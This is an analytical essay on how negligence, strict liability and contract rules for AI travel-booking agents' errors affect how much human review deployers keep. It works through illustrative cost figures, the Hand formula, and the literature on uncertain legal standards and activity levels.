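# How liability for AI agent errors affects the human oversight that businesses keep

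## AI booking agents, the businesses that deploy them, and the forms of human oversight

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, such as searching, choosing and paying, without a person directing each one. A business that uses an agent to serve its customers is the agent's deployer. In travel, agents now search for hotels, reserve rooms and handle changes, and like human clerks they sometimes get a reservation wrong. Whoever has to pay for those mistakes has a reason to prevent them. One way is human oversight, meaning any arrangement that lets a person catch, stop or correct an agent's error before or after it takes effect. Oversight also costs money, so how much of it a deployer keeps, and how good it is, depends partly on who the law makes pay for the mistakes.

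*AI Concierge Services*, a note on booking contracts by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a traveller flying to Rome who asks an agent for a quiet hotel by the sea in Naples. The agent reserves a room in Naples, Florida. The traveller finds out when the confirmations arrive, and the room is non-refundable. This is a booking error, meaning a reservation that does not match the traveller's request or a failure to make the reservation at all.

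Several parties could have prevented the loss from booking a hotel in the wrong Naples. The traveller could have typed "Naples, Italy", or read the details before paying if the agent displayed them. The deployer, perhaps an online travel agency, could have added a rule that compares the hotel's country with the flight's destination, or paid an employee to check non-refundable bookings. The developer, which is the company that builds the AI model or agent, could have trained the agent to ask which Naples the traveller meant, and only the developer could fix this for every deployer at once. The hotel could have allowed free cancellation within an hour of booking, though it did nothing wrong, since it received a valid order and held the room. The airline also did nothing wrong, since it sold a seat to the right city.

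The card issuer, the bank behind the traveller's card, knew the least and saw only a charge from a Florida hotel that looked like any other. If the traveller later disputes the charge and the issuer reverses it through a chargeback, the money comes from the merchant of record, the business named on the card statement as having taken the payment. That business may be neither the deployer nor the developer. Morgan Lewis expects everyone in the chain to have a plausible explanation. The hotel may blame stale information on the booking platform, the platform may blame its AI vendor, and the vendor may blame an ambiguous prompt or the way its client configured the software.

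### Four kinds of error

Morgan Lewis lists seven types of error that the contracts between these companies should cover. These fall into four groups based on what a human checker can do about them.

The Florida room is an example of a misread instruction, as is a change or cancellation that the traveller never approved. The evidence is in the conversation, so anyone who compares the request with the reservation has a fair chance of spotting the problem. The traveller has the best chance because she knows what she meant.

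Wrong supplier data is much harder to see. The agent follows the request, but the hotel, the airline or an intermediary has sent it a false price or a room that no longer exists. Airlines occasionally publish a fare of zero or close to it by accident. View from the Wing's *United Airlines Change Means They Can Ban Customers Who Complain Too Much* reports that, under its contract with passengers, United will not honour such fares but will reimburse non-refundable costs that a passenger incurred because of them. An agent that found such a fare and then reserved a non-refundable hotel around it would have done what the traveller asked, and a reviewer who compared the request with the bookings would approve both the fare and the hotel.

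Failed and duplicate transactions arise in the connections between the companies' systems. The hotel's system may accept an order but its reply never reaches the agent, so the agent tries again and the traveller ends up with two rooms. Or the payment may go through when the reservation does not. Approving bookings in advance does little to prevent these errors, since the proposed booking was correct. A routine program that matches payments against reservations would probably catch them better than a person.

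Finally, the agent may reserve the right room but misstate its terms, for example by describing it as refundable when it is not or by leaving out a resort fee. The traveller then agrees based on false information, and a confirmation screen that repeats the error offers no protection. Morgan Lewis warns that such a statement can legally count as misleading consumers even if no human wrote it.

### Four forms of oversight and their costs

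Suppose that an online agency's agent makes 1,000 bookings a day. The figures that follow are round assumptions, but they give an idea of the proportions.

In the most thorough arrangement, an employee approves each action in advance, reading the request and the proposed booking before releasing the payment. At two minutes per booking, checking about 1,000 bookings a day takes about 33 hours of work, or slightly more than four full-time shifts. Every traveller has to wait, and the fare may rise or the last room may be sold in the meantime. An agency that sells through the night also needs night staff. The advantage is that the check comes before any payment, which is the only time a mistaken booking for a non-refundable room can be stopped without losing money.

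The deployer can also pass this task to the traveller, which takes almost no staff time. For non-refundable bookings, Morgan Lewis suggests a screen on which the traveller must confirm the destination, dates, number of travellers, total price and cancellation terms. The traveller knows whether these details are right, but Morgan Lewis notes that she may be chatting from the back of a taxi. The firm also finds it unconvincing for a company to advertise a hands-free assistant while its terms require the customer to verify every detail.

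It costs far less to have software select the doubtful bookings and send only those to a person. If it flags 5% of the day's 1,000 bookings and each takes six minutes to review, the agency pays for five hours of work, and the other 950 travellers do not wait. How many errors this catches depends on the rule used to flag bookings. Comparing the hotel's country with the flight's destination would catch the Florida room, but relying on the agent's own confidence estimate might well miss it, because an agent that overlooked the ambiguity would still report high confidence.

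An agency can instead let all bookings through and check a sample afterwards. Checking twenty bookings a day at six minutes each takes two hours and delays no one, but it usually comes too late to help a traveller wrongly booked into a non-refundable room. Sampling is meant to find recurring faults, so that the deployer can change the agent's instructions or stop using it for some kinds of trip. It finds rare faults slowly. At an agency with 1,000 bookings a day, a fault that spoils one booking in 1,000 will turn up in a daily sample of twenty about once in fifty days, by which time it will have affected about fifty travellers.

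The last form is a staffed route for corrections, where the traveller can reach a person with authority to cancel, rebook or refund. If ten travellers a day need twenty minutes each, the work takes a little over three hours. But travellers may need help at any hour, and keeping one post open around the clock requires 24 paid hours a day, most of them spent waiting for requests. Any delay in reaching the employee affects a traveller who is already in difficulty. The route also works only if the traveller notices the error in time and the employee can spend the agency's money when the hotel refuses a refund. Morgan Lewis nonetheless suggests that reaching a human before check-in closes may sometimes be the service's most important feature, and notes that a last-minute replacement room can cost three times the original.

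### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

Google opened hotel booking in AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine, on 27 August 2026. In Google's account of the procedure (Byers, 2026, *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search*), the user states her plans and preferences and receives a list of hotels. She picks one, asks AI Mode to help complete the booking, selects a room type, reviews details such as the cancellation policy and pays through Google Pay. The service began in the United States, in English, with ten partners, including Booking.com, Expedia, Hilton and Marriott. For flights, AI Mode can assemble an itinerary, but the user buys the ticket from the airline or another booking site. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, attributes agents' general difficulty with flight purchases to airline distribution economics, fraud controls and complicated fares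 rather than to weakness in the models.

So Google still requires the traveller to approve a booking before it is made. Correcting a mistake afterwards falls to the hotel or booking platform, which is the merchant of record and handles customer service, though Byers told PhocusWire, a travel industry publication, that this arrangement could change in future. He also said that partners receive only the data relevant to the booking and none of the earlier conversation in AI Mode. That is good for privacy, but in a case like Naples, the employee who takes the complaint can see only a valid order for a room in Florida, because the company never received the original request.

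Other sellers differed in how much of a booking they let AI handle. Booking.com launched its own agent in September, which could book trips, concert tickets and restaurants, according to *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026). The hotel groups Radisson and Motel 6 introduced apps inside OpenAI's ChatGPT in July that help users find a hotel but take no payment, according to *Hotels are moving into ChatGPT, but not the payment* (Constantin, 2026). The same article cites research by the consultancy Accenture in which only 9% of people wanted AI to buy for them. Connections between chatbots and sellers were also unreliable that summer. When reporters tested them for Skift's *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026), ChatGPT at first responded that it could not use the Booking.com, Expedia and Viator apps they had already connected, and it needed further prompting before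 it did.

United Airlines, by contrast, announced on 11 November 2026 that it would bar unauthorised third-party agents, both on its own website and app and through travel agencies and aggregators. Vasile (2026), in *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers*, called this the first such move by a US airline. The company explained its reasons in *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (United Airlines, 2026). Travellers who share their login details with an outside assistant may expose sensitive information, and the assistant may make unintended purchases, change an account or spend frequent-flyer miles. Automated actions may also break federal aviation and transport rules, since a human must acknowledge at check-in that the bags hold no banned substances such as explosives.

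The last of these is about check-in, so it is hardly a reason to forbid an agent from buying a ticket. United also has a commercial motive. Cross (2026), in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines*, reports that the airline's chief executive, Scott Kirby, does not want agents to become a new intermediary between United and its passengers, and that searches by bots already cost the company money. Smalley (2026), in *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats*, notes that Bank of America shares United's worry about passwords and had told customers a week earlier never to share theirs with agents.

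The new contract wording is unusual because human approval makes no difference to whether a booking breaks the rule. The definition, reproduced in Schlappig's *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (2026), covers software that acts autonomously or semi-autonomously "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions". Cross reports that United may cancel any reservation that breaks the rule. The press release refers to "personal" assistants, which suggests that the airline has in mind tools that travellers bring with them, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, both mentioned in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). It is less clear how United would treat an agency that uses its own AI agent and has an employee approve each ticket. United's competitors have chosen different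 policies. According to Cross, Southwest lets ChatGPT users browse its flights and follow a link to its website, while Delta completes bookings through its own assistant and has no partnership that would let outside agents do so.

### The legal terms

A traveller who wants compensation for the Florida room can seek it under contract law, which enforces promises, or tort law, which imposes duties that people owe one another without any promise, such as a driver's duty to a pedestrian.

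Most tort claims for accidents rest on negligence, under which a party pays for harm only if it took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, subject to listed defences. Contract claims often resemble strict liability. An agency that promised a room in Italy and delivered one in Florida has broken its promise, even if it tested its AI agent thoroughly. But an agency may promise less, such as only to use reasonable care in passing on orders, and its terms may make the traveller bear the loss.

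If a human clerk had typed the wrong Naples, vicarious liability could also apply. Under that rule, an employer pays for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired, trained and supervised them well. An AI agent is not an employee, and software is not a person whom the law can hold to a standard of care. A court must therefore either look for carelessness in the deployer's own conduct or treat the agent's act as the deployer's. The word "agent" adds some confusion because in law it means someone with authority to act for another. Whether a booking program binds the agency, the hotel or the traveller is a separate question, and Morgan Lewis advises that a company's label for its bot, such as "mere tool", may not settle it.

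A wrong booking also differs from the accidents around which negligence law developed, because it usually injures no one and damages no property. The traveller loses the price of the room and pays for another, perhaps along with a taxi and a change fee. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States often refuse negligence claims for it. There are exceptions, for instance where a business took on responsibility for a service and the customer relied on it. Much of the liability for booking errors in travel therefore comes from contract, consumer statutes and the rules of the card networks. Because most of the harm is financial, the cost of errors is easier to compare with the cost of checking.

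These rules give a deployer different reasons to check. If the agency must pay for the Florida room however careful it was, a check is worth having only when it prevents errors or makes them cheaper to fix. Under negligence, a check can also serve as proof of reasonable care, but only if it is verifiable, meaning that it can be proved to a court. The agency can easily produce a log of approvals, but it usually can't prove how attentively anyone read the bookings. An employee who clears all 1,000 of the day's bookings alone in an eight-hour shift has less than 29 seconds for each, yet she leaves the same log as a team of four or five who spent two minutes on each. Does making the deployer pay for an agent's errors lead to checking that catches them, or only to a record that somebody checked?

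## How much checking is worth its cost: the level of care

Checking is worth buying as long as it prevents more loss than it costs. Economists of accident law write this as a sum. Let x be the amount an agency spends on checking one booking, p(x) the chance that the booking still goes wrong, and L the loss if it does. The average cost of a booking's errors, together with the effort to prevent them, is then

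x + p(x)L

The efficient level of care is the x that minimizes this total. A higher x would make errors rarer, but the extra care would cost more than the harm it prevented.

Both terms cover more than the agency's own money. L includes the traveller's losses even if the agency never refunds them, and x includes the cost to the traveller of any delay.

Usually the first dollar of checking prevents more errors than the tenth. In that case the total cost of checking and expected losses is lowest where one more dollar of checking would prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss. In symbols, −p′(x)L = 1, where p′(x) is the change in the chance of error per extra dollar. An agency that spends less than this could save money by checking more, but beyond this point each extra dollar of checking prevents less than a dollar of expected loss.

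### Four ways to review a booking

A hypothetical agency has an AI agent that gets 1% of bookings wrong, at a loss of $300 each. The agency could do nothing, or it could have an employee who costs $30 an hour check the bookings. Glancing at every booking would take 24 seconds and cost $0.20 per booking, and would catch 5% of the errors. Reading every booking attentively would take four minutes and cost $2.00 per booking, and would catch 80%. The agency could also have software pick out the riskiest 10% of bookings, which contain 60% of the errors, and have the employee read only those attentively.

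| Review | Cost of review per booking | Errors caught | Total cost per booking, 1% error rate | Total cost per booking, 0.2% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.00 | 0% | $3.00 | $0.60 |
| Glance at every booking | $0.20 | 5% | $3.05 | $0.77 |
| Attentive review of every booking | $2.00 | 80% | $2.60 | $2.12 |
| Attentive review of the riskiest 10% | $0.20 | 48% | $1.76 | $0.51 |

In the last row, one booking in ten gets a $2.00 review, so review costs an average of $0.20 per booking. The reviewer sees 60% of the errors and catches 80% of those, or 48% of all errors. At the 1% error rate, the 52% of errors that are missed cost an average of $1.56 per booking, which brings the total to $1.76.

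The glance and the selective review cost the same, but the selective review catches nearly ten times as many errors. Among the riskiest bookings, 6% are wrong, so reading one attentively costs $2.00 and prevents an average loss of $14.40. Fewer than 1 in 200 of the other bookings are wrong, so the same $2.00 reading prevents an average loss of only $1.07.

In the table, moving from no review to a glance also raises the total cost, and only a much larger effort brings it down. A manager who tried a little checking of everything and found that it lost money might wrongly conclude that no amount of checking is worth its cost. The marginal condition above does not help here because it assumes that returns diminish from the start. The returns to attention may not, since a reader needs some minimum time to understand a booking at all. The manager has to compare the total costs of whole arrangements.

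In the last column, the agent has improved and errs in only 0.2% of bookings. Attentive review of everything, which used to save $0.40 per booking compared with no review, now costs $1.52 more. With these costs and catch rates, attentive review of everything is better than no review only if the agent errs in more than about 0.83% of bookings, and better than selective review only above about 1.9%. Selective review still saves money until the error rate falls to about 0.14%, or one booking in 720.

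That last figure depends on the software still finding the risky bookings. It may not, because developers may first fix the errors that are easiest to flag. Once an agent has learned to ask which Naples the traveller means, for example, its remaining mistakes will be stranger. At the 0.2% error rate, selective review is cheaper than no review only if the riskiest tenth of bookings contains at least 42% of the errors.

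The size of the loss matters as much as the chance of error. If a mistake on a honeymoon package would cost $3,000, an attentive reading saves $4.80 on average even with the better agent, so the agency should read every such package. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, takes a similar view without figures. He notes that a deployer could avoid harm by verifying every output by hand but would lose much of the agent's benefit. Still, he suggests that a doctor might be expected to check every vital scan.

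### The Hand formula

American negligence law has a well-known version of this comparison, which comes from a case about human oversight. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on the sinking of a barge, the Anna C, in New York Harbor in January 1944. A deckhand and a harbourmaster had adjusted the lines of a row of moored barges, and the row broke loose. The Anna C drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull. Two tugs with pumps were close enough to keep her afloat, but nobody on board noticed the leak. The bargee, the employee who looked after her, had gone ashore the evening before.

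The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss because the barge's attendant was absent. Judge Learned Hand wrote that no general rule could settle this. The owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L.

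Hand wrote that the danger rises when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded, but he did not require someone to be on board at all times, because "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, when tugs were constantly moving barges in and out. It left open whether he had to be there at night. The court thus required oversight selectively, with the employee present when the risk was high.

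The court also found no reason to think that the deckhand and the harbourmaster would have listened to the bargee if he had protested about the lines, so it did not blame the owner for the barges breaking loose. But the bargee could have found the leak and called the tugs. The owner therefore recovered all the damage from the collision with the tanker but only two-thirds of the further loss from the sinking.

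Taken literally, the formula can give the wrong answer, because it compares the cost of a precaution with the whole expected loss, and most precautions prevent only part of that loss. In the invented agency, a glance costs $0.20 and prevents only $0.15 of loss. But errors cost $3.00 per booking, so B is far below PL, and a court would have to call the agency careless for not glancing. The court should instead compare the cost of the extra precaution with the loss it would have prevented, which is the marginal condition again. On that reading, an agency that already reviews its riskiest bookings does not have to read the rest, because doing so would cost another $1.80 per booking and prevent only $0.96 of loss.

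### Why two different rules can lead to the same checking

If the agency is strictly liable, it pays for its reviewers and for every error they miss, which is the full total in the table. It will choose selective review, at $1.76, because that is cheapest both for the agency and for everyone together. Strict liability does not lead it to read every booking. Herbosch points out that a liable party may prefer to compensate victims when prevention would cost more than the harm.

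Now suppose the rule is negligence, and the court knows all the figures and treats selective review as reasonable care. An agency that reviews selectively pays $0.20 per booking and owes travellers nothing. If it drops the review, it becomes liable for all its errors and pays $3.00. If it reads every booking, it pays $2.00 and gains no further protection. So it again chooses selective review.

The same reasoning works for any figures. Suppose x* is the efficient level of care and the court requires exactly that much. A firm that spends x* pays no damages, and spending more brings no legal benefit. A firm that spends less pays x + p(x)L. This is at least x* + p(x*)L, because x* minimises the sum, and is therefore more than x*. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) cites J. P. Brown's 1973 article *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* as an early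 source for the result that firms exactly meet a known and correctly set standard.

The two rules still differ, because the agency bears the remaining $1.56 of errors per booking under strict liability and the traveller bears it under negligence. The economist Steven Shavell showed that who bears such costs affects how much of an activity a firm takes on. Both rules require a judge to know that the booking was wrong and what the error cost. Negligence also requires the judge to know how often the agent errs, what review costs and how many errors it catches, and the agency has to predict the judge's answer.

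### When the agency cannot predict the court

Under a standard such as "reasonable care", a firm has only a rough idea of what a court will demand. In their paper for the economics bureau of the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell worked out how a firm responds to this uncertainty if it wants only to minimise its average costs. They found two opposing effects. A careless firm may escape liability, which weakens its reason to take care. But each additional precaution raises the chance that the court will excuse the firm from the whole loss, which gives it a reason to take more care than is efficient.

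Their result is easy to put in the terms used here, although their own x measures carelessness. Let q(x) be the chance that a court finds a firm careless when it spends x on checking. The firm then minimises x + q(x)p(x)L. Starting from the efficient level, one more dollar of care changes the firm's own costs by

1 − q(x) + q′(x)p(x)L

The term 1 − q(x) is the firm's chance of escaping liability. The last term is negative because more care makes the firm less likely to be found liable. If the whole expression is positive, the firm will check less than is efficient, and if it is negative, the firm will check more.

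The invented agency could review too much or too little, depending on how it expects courts to rule. Suppose it could extend its attentive review from the riskiest 10% of bookings to the riskiest 30%, which contain 75% of the errors. The total cost would rise from $1.76 to $1.80, so the extension would not be worthwhile. But if the agency expects a court to find it careless half the time when it reviews 10% and only a fifth of the time when it reviews 30%, its own expected costs fall from $0.98 to $0.84 per booking, and it extends the review. Now suppose courts rarely find anyone careless, so that the chance of liability is 10% without review and 8% with selective review. The agency's own costs are then $0.30 without review and $0.32 with selective review, so it drops the review, although this raises the total cost by $1.24.

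Uncertainty about the standard alone could never make it worthwhile for an agency to spend $2.00 on reading every booking, because selective review would cost it no more than $1.76 even if the court always ruled against it. The agency would need another reason to read them all, such as damages greater than the loss, or a fear of lawsuits out of proportion to their average cost. Calfee and Craswell show that such risk aversion does strengthen the tendency towards too much care.

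Calfee and Craswell show that firms are quite likely to take excessive care even when courts demand too much as often as too little, because being slightly too careful wastes only a little money, while being slightly too careless may mean paying for the entire loss. Too little care is most likely where efficient care removes almost all the risk, because an adverse finding then costs little. As the invented agency's agent improves, the loss that remains after selective review falls from $1.56 to $0.31 per booking. Other things being equal, the agency should then be less tempted to check too much and more tempted to check too little.

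Courts could remove the sudden jump in liability by charging a careless agency only for the additional errors that its carelessness caused. Calfee and Craswell find that this corrects the tendency to take too much care but leaves the tendency to take too little, since the agency may still escape payment. A court could offset that by multiplying damages, but it would need to know the agency's chance of escaping. In practice, it is hard to tell whether proper review would have caught a particular error. The common law sometimes makes a negligent party pay for the whole loss in such cases, so the agency might owe the full price of the Florida room even though an attentive reviewer misses one error in five.

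This problem does not arise under strict liability, because the agency pays regardless of what the court thinks of its checking. That is an advantage in a rule for AI agents, since neither firms nor judges have much experience of what reasonable review looks like. Later writers generally cite Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) for the analysis of uncertainty.

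### Care that someone has to repeat

The model also assumes that a firm always achieves the level of care it chooses. Grady (2019), in *The American Negligence Rule*, explains why this assumption fits some precautions better than others, using a distinction he first drew in 1988. A durable precaution, such as a fence or a fire escape, needs one investment and lasts a long time. A non-durable precaution is "basically labor" that someone must repeat each time, such as checking the blind spot before every lane change. The two kinds usually work together, since someone has to check the fence for holes. Sometimes one can replace the other, as when a device in the car checks the blind spot automatically.

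At a travel agency, a program that compares the hotel's country with the flight's destination is a durable precaution, and reading the flagged bookings is a non-durable one. The hypothetical agency here makes 1,000 bookings a day, and its AI agent gets 1% of them wrong. Staff read 100 flagged bookings a day, six of which are wrong, and they catch 80% of those errors, missing slightly more than one a day. Over a year, more than 400 wrong bookings get past employees who are doing the job as well as the agency can sensibly expect.

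Grady's reading of American cases suggests that an agency with an efficient plan of review can still pay damages under negligence, though in the simple theory it never does. Courts treat a bad plan differently from a single failure to carry out a good one. A surgeon who never counts the sponges has a bad plan, and a comparison of costs and benefits is enough to condemn it. If he always counts but once miscounts, a jury may still hold him liable, even though his plan was good and nobody could count perfectly at a reasonable cost. The jury may also forgive him, as juries have forgiven pharmacists for dispensing the wrong drug, which is perhaps the closest medical equivalent of a clerk booking the wrong room. Grady calls the result a "stochastic tax", because the same sort of lapse can bring large damages in one case and none in the next.

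This moves negligence closer to strict liability for the bookings that employees read. If the invented agency had to pay for every error its reviewers missed, it would owe $0.36 per booking on top of the $0.20 it spends on review. It would owe nothing for the four errors a day among the bookings that nobody read, because reading them was not worth the cost. So the agency may face more liability for a booking that an employee checked badly than for one that no employee saw.

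Cooter and Porat (2014), in *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*, model lapses differently. They argue that nobody can choose an exact level of precaution, and that each act is more like a draw from a range of possible levels. In their example, a motorist driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles aims for 65 miles per hour on a road where 70 is reasonable. Near the end his attention slips, and he has an accident at 73. He could not have held his speed perfectly, but he could have made a slip less likely by sleeping well, taking breaks or checking the speedometer more often. Cooter and Porat call these steps second-order precautions. For a booking reviewer, they would include training, rest and a sensible number of bookings per hour.

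Courts usually hold the driver liable however well he prepared. Cooter and Porat argue that this distorts behaviour, because people may switch to methods that produce fewer lapses even if those methods cause more harm overall. A travel agency might similarly replace a human reviewer with weaker software that has no lapses of attention. They propose a "lapse defense", under which a defendant could escape liability in certain circumstances by showing reasonable second-order precautions. Courts seldom see these precautions unless the defendant reveals them, and Cooter and Porat expect that the defence would give defendants a reason to keep the evidence. For an agency, however, this evidence would mostly consist of rosters and training records, which are easier to produce than attentive review.

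Grady reports that American courts rarely let juries hear about a defendant's earlier lapses when deciding liability, apparently for fear that a small and unlucky sample would ruin a competent surgeon or pharmacist. They are more willing to admit earlier accidents that point to a specific hazard, such as a cement divider that other shoppers had tripped over. An AI agent's repeated confusion of cities with the same name looks more like a specific hazard than a surgeon's lapse. The agent's past errors might therefore be easier to use as evidence than the past error rate of the employee who checks it.

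Herbosch sees a case for slightly relaxing the standard of care for deployers who oversee AI systems in repetitive, routine tasks, since people are bad at continuous attention and those who must override frequent warnings start to ignore the important ones. This seems fair to the person doing the checking, but it is less convincing for the business that gave her the task, because the business decides how many bookings she reads and how many false alarms she gets. If nobody can do the task well, the agency's mistake is in its plan, and a relaxed standard for lapses in attention should not excuse that.

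### Counting what the reviewer can catch

A reviewer also has to be able to find errors. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin argued in 2026 that laws on human oversight require a person to be present and assume that the person can find errors. Htin's example is a hospital tool that detects tumours from patterns too subtle for human eyes. A doctor cannot verify what she cannot see, so Htin reasons that the burden B approaches infinity and the Hand formula no longer works. Courts may then rely on hindsight and infer carelessness because something went wrong.

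Htin would make the formula usable again by specifying which precautions count toward B. Deployers would have to design review around what people can do, for instance by asking a reviewer for her own judgment before she sees the machine's, and train staff on the system's failures. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust and open to human supervision. Both would have to monitor the system in use and report its failures. These reports would also give courts better figures for P.

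Htin is right that courts should care about a reviewer's real capacity, and *Carroll Towing* gives some support for this, since the court asked what the bargee could have prevented. But that capacity affects the benefit of a review, not its burden. A hopeless review is often cheap but has little or no benefit. The invented agency's glance has a burden of $0.20, which is far from infinite, and it fails the test because it prevents only $0.15 of loss. The formula still works here, since it implies that the agency should drop the glance and look for a better precaution, which may mean improving the agent or keeping it away from some bookings.

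The article also compares B with the whole of PL, the same reading that appears to require the useless glance. When it argues that developers can often prevent harm more cheaply than users can, it labels the users' burden of oversight PL, although time spent on oversight is a burden (B), not an expected loss (PL).

Unlike Htin's tumours, most booking errors are visible to a person with enough time. Htin's objection applies better to false data from a supplier, which an employee will not notice by comparing the booking with the request, however long she takes. Employees could therefore catch 80% of errors overall but almost none of one kind.

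The proposal's practical weakness is that following any widely recognised risk-management standard would count as initial evidence of reasonable care. Courts can verify this from documents, which is part of the attraction, but the documents mainly describe a process. An agency could work through all 36 questions in the design framework Htin recommends, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, and still give its reviewers 24 seconds per booking. The catch rate would be better evidence. An agency could estimate it by mixing known errors of each kind into the bookings its staff review, without telling them which bookings contain the errors, and counting how many they catch.

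## How many decisions are handed to the agent: the level of activity

A travel agency can check its AI agent's bookings as closely as it should and still cause too many errors, because it may give the agent too many bookings. Economists distinguish the level of care, such as how closely the agency checks, from the level of activity, which is how often someone does something risky and in what kinds of cases. The agency sets its level of activity when it decides how many bookings the agent handles and whether they include only single hotel stays or also honeymoons with six flights.

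In the simple theory, negligence and strict liability lead to the same level of care. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that they lead to different levels of activity. He gives the example of a driver who may hit a pedestrian he has never met. A careful driver still injures someone occasionally, but under negligence he owes nothing for it, so he considers only what the trip is worth to him when deciding whether to drive, and he may set off "on a mere whim". Under strict liability he pays whenever he injures someone, so he drives only if the trip is worth more to him than the damages he expects to pay.

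In symbols, let x be the level of care, y the level of activity and l(x) the expected loss from each unit of activity. Let a(x, y) be what the activity is worth to the driver after the cost of his care. The gain to everyone together is

a(x, y) − y·l(x)

A strictly liable driver pays y·l(x) in damages, so he is left with exactly this amount, and the choices that are best for him are also best overall. Under negligence, he takes the care the court requires, x̄, pays no damages, and is left with a(x̄, y). He therefore keeps driving until another mile is worth nothing to him, although he should stop when another mile is worth only l(x̄).

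### A booking that earns $1.00 and loses $0.56

The invented agency does best with selective review, which costs $0.20 per booking and leaves an expected loss of $1.56. Suppose one kind of booking is worth $1.20, all of which goes to the agency, so it keeps $1.00 after paying for review. Under a negligence rule, the agency has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the remaining errors, so it lets the agent make the booking. But the traveller loses $1.56 on average, so the two together are $0.56 worse off. If 300 of the day's 1,000 bookings are like this, the waste is $168 a day, even though the agency uses the best review plan available.

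The agency should not let the agent make this booking, because the booking is worth less than its total cost of $1.76. Closer review would not help, since selective review is the cheapest arrangement. Under strict liability, the agency would reach the same conclusion by itself, because it would lose an average of $0.56 on each such booking.

The comparison changes if the alternative is a human clerk, because clerks make mistakes too. Suppose a clerk's errors would cost travellers $2.50 per booking. Moving the work to the agent then saves them $0.94, but a careful agency under a negligence rule has no reason to count that either, so it may delegate too little. Vicarious liability, however, gives the agency a reason to prefer the agent even when the agent is no safer. The agency pays when its clerk is careless, but it may owe nothing for the same mistake by an agent that it tested and reviewed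 properly.

Shavell finds that a court limited to negligence should usually demand somewhat more than the efficient level of care, because a stricter standard makes the activity less profitable. Suppose the court makes the agency extend attentive review to the riskiest 30% of bookings. Review then costs $0.60 per booking, but the total cost per booking rises by only $0.04. A booking worth $0.40 no longer covers its review, so the agency drops it. That saves $1.36 overall, enough to offset the $0.04 increase on 34 other bookings. But the booking worth $1.20 still goes ahead. If the court demanded attentive review of every booking, the agency would find it cheaper to keep selective review and pay damages. Shavell notes that a standard so high that firms choose to break it amounts to strict liability.

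Negligence can also reduce activity. Gilo and Guttel (2009), in *Negligence and Insufficient Activity*, point out that a firm may deliberately stay small so that an expensive precaution never becomes worth its cost. For example, software might cost a travel agency $100,000 a year and prevent all of its errors, which cause $0.50 of loss per booking. A court would require the software only above 200,000 bookings a year. If the agency earns $1.00 per booking and could sell 220,000, it would make $120,000 after buying the software, but nearly $200,000 by staying just under 200,000 bookings without it. Counting the travellers' losses, the larger volume with the software is better by about $20,000. According to a published reply, *Insufficient Analysis of Insufficient Activity*, Gilo and Guttel would sometimes impose liability for omitting a precaution even when it costs more than the loss it prevents,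 to remove the advantage of staying small. The problem depends on precautions with a large fixed cost, so it applies more to software than to human review, whose cost grows with the number of bookings.

American courts generally reserve strict liability in tort for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) defends the danger requirement but argues that common activities should qualify too. Excluding common activities seems especially odd for AI agents, since the losses that negligence liability does not cover grow as delegation spreads. But booking the wrong hotel room is not dangerous in the courts' sense, so including common activities would not by itself make agencies strictly liable for booking errors.

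### When the person who bears the loss is a customer

A pedestrian gets nothing from someone else's drive and has no say in it, but a traveller is a customer who can refuse the service or insist on paying less for it. According to Shavell, this difference changes how the rules compare.

A customer who understands the risk considers what Shavell calls the "full" price, which is the market price plus the losses she expects to bear herself. Suppose an assistant saves a traveller trouble worth $1.20, and competition pushes the booking fee down to the agency's costs, which consist only of review and any refunds. Under negligence, the fee is $0.20 and the traveller bears $1.56 of expected loss, so the full price is $1.76. Under strict liability, the fee itself rises to $1.76 because the agency must cover its refunds. A traveller who knows the risk books some other way under either rule, because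 the full price exceeds $1.20. An agency that earned $1.00 after review from a well-informed traveller would be giving her a service worth at least $2.76, and that booking would be worth making.

If she puts her expected loss at only $0.16, the service seems to cost her $0.36 under negligence, so she accepts it and loses $0.56 on average. Under strict liability the fee is $1.76 whatever she believes, so she declines. Strict liability also helps a traveller who overestimates her losses. If she expects errors to cost her $4.00, then under negligence she turns down an assistant that is worth $3.00 to her and would leave her $1.24 better off. Under strict liability she accepts it, because the agency would compensate her for any error. Strict liability can therefore increase delegation as well as reduce it.

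These are Shavell's results for sellers and customers when only the seller can prevent errors. "Efficient" means both the care and the number of purchases are right.

| What customers know about the risk | Strict liability | Negligence | No liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk of each seller | Efficient | Efficient | Efficient |
| Only the average risk | Efficient | Efficient | Too little care |
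| They misjudge the average risk | Efficient | Right care, wrong number of purchases | Too little care, wrong number of purchases |

The last column matters for an agency whose terms exclude all liability. Shavell's example is food poisoning. If diners know only the average risk across restaurants, a restaurant that pays for better hygiene cannot charge more for its meals, because diners cannot tell it apart from the others. So no restaurant pays for better hygiene.

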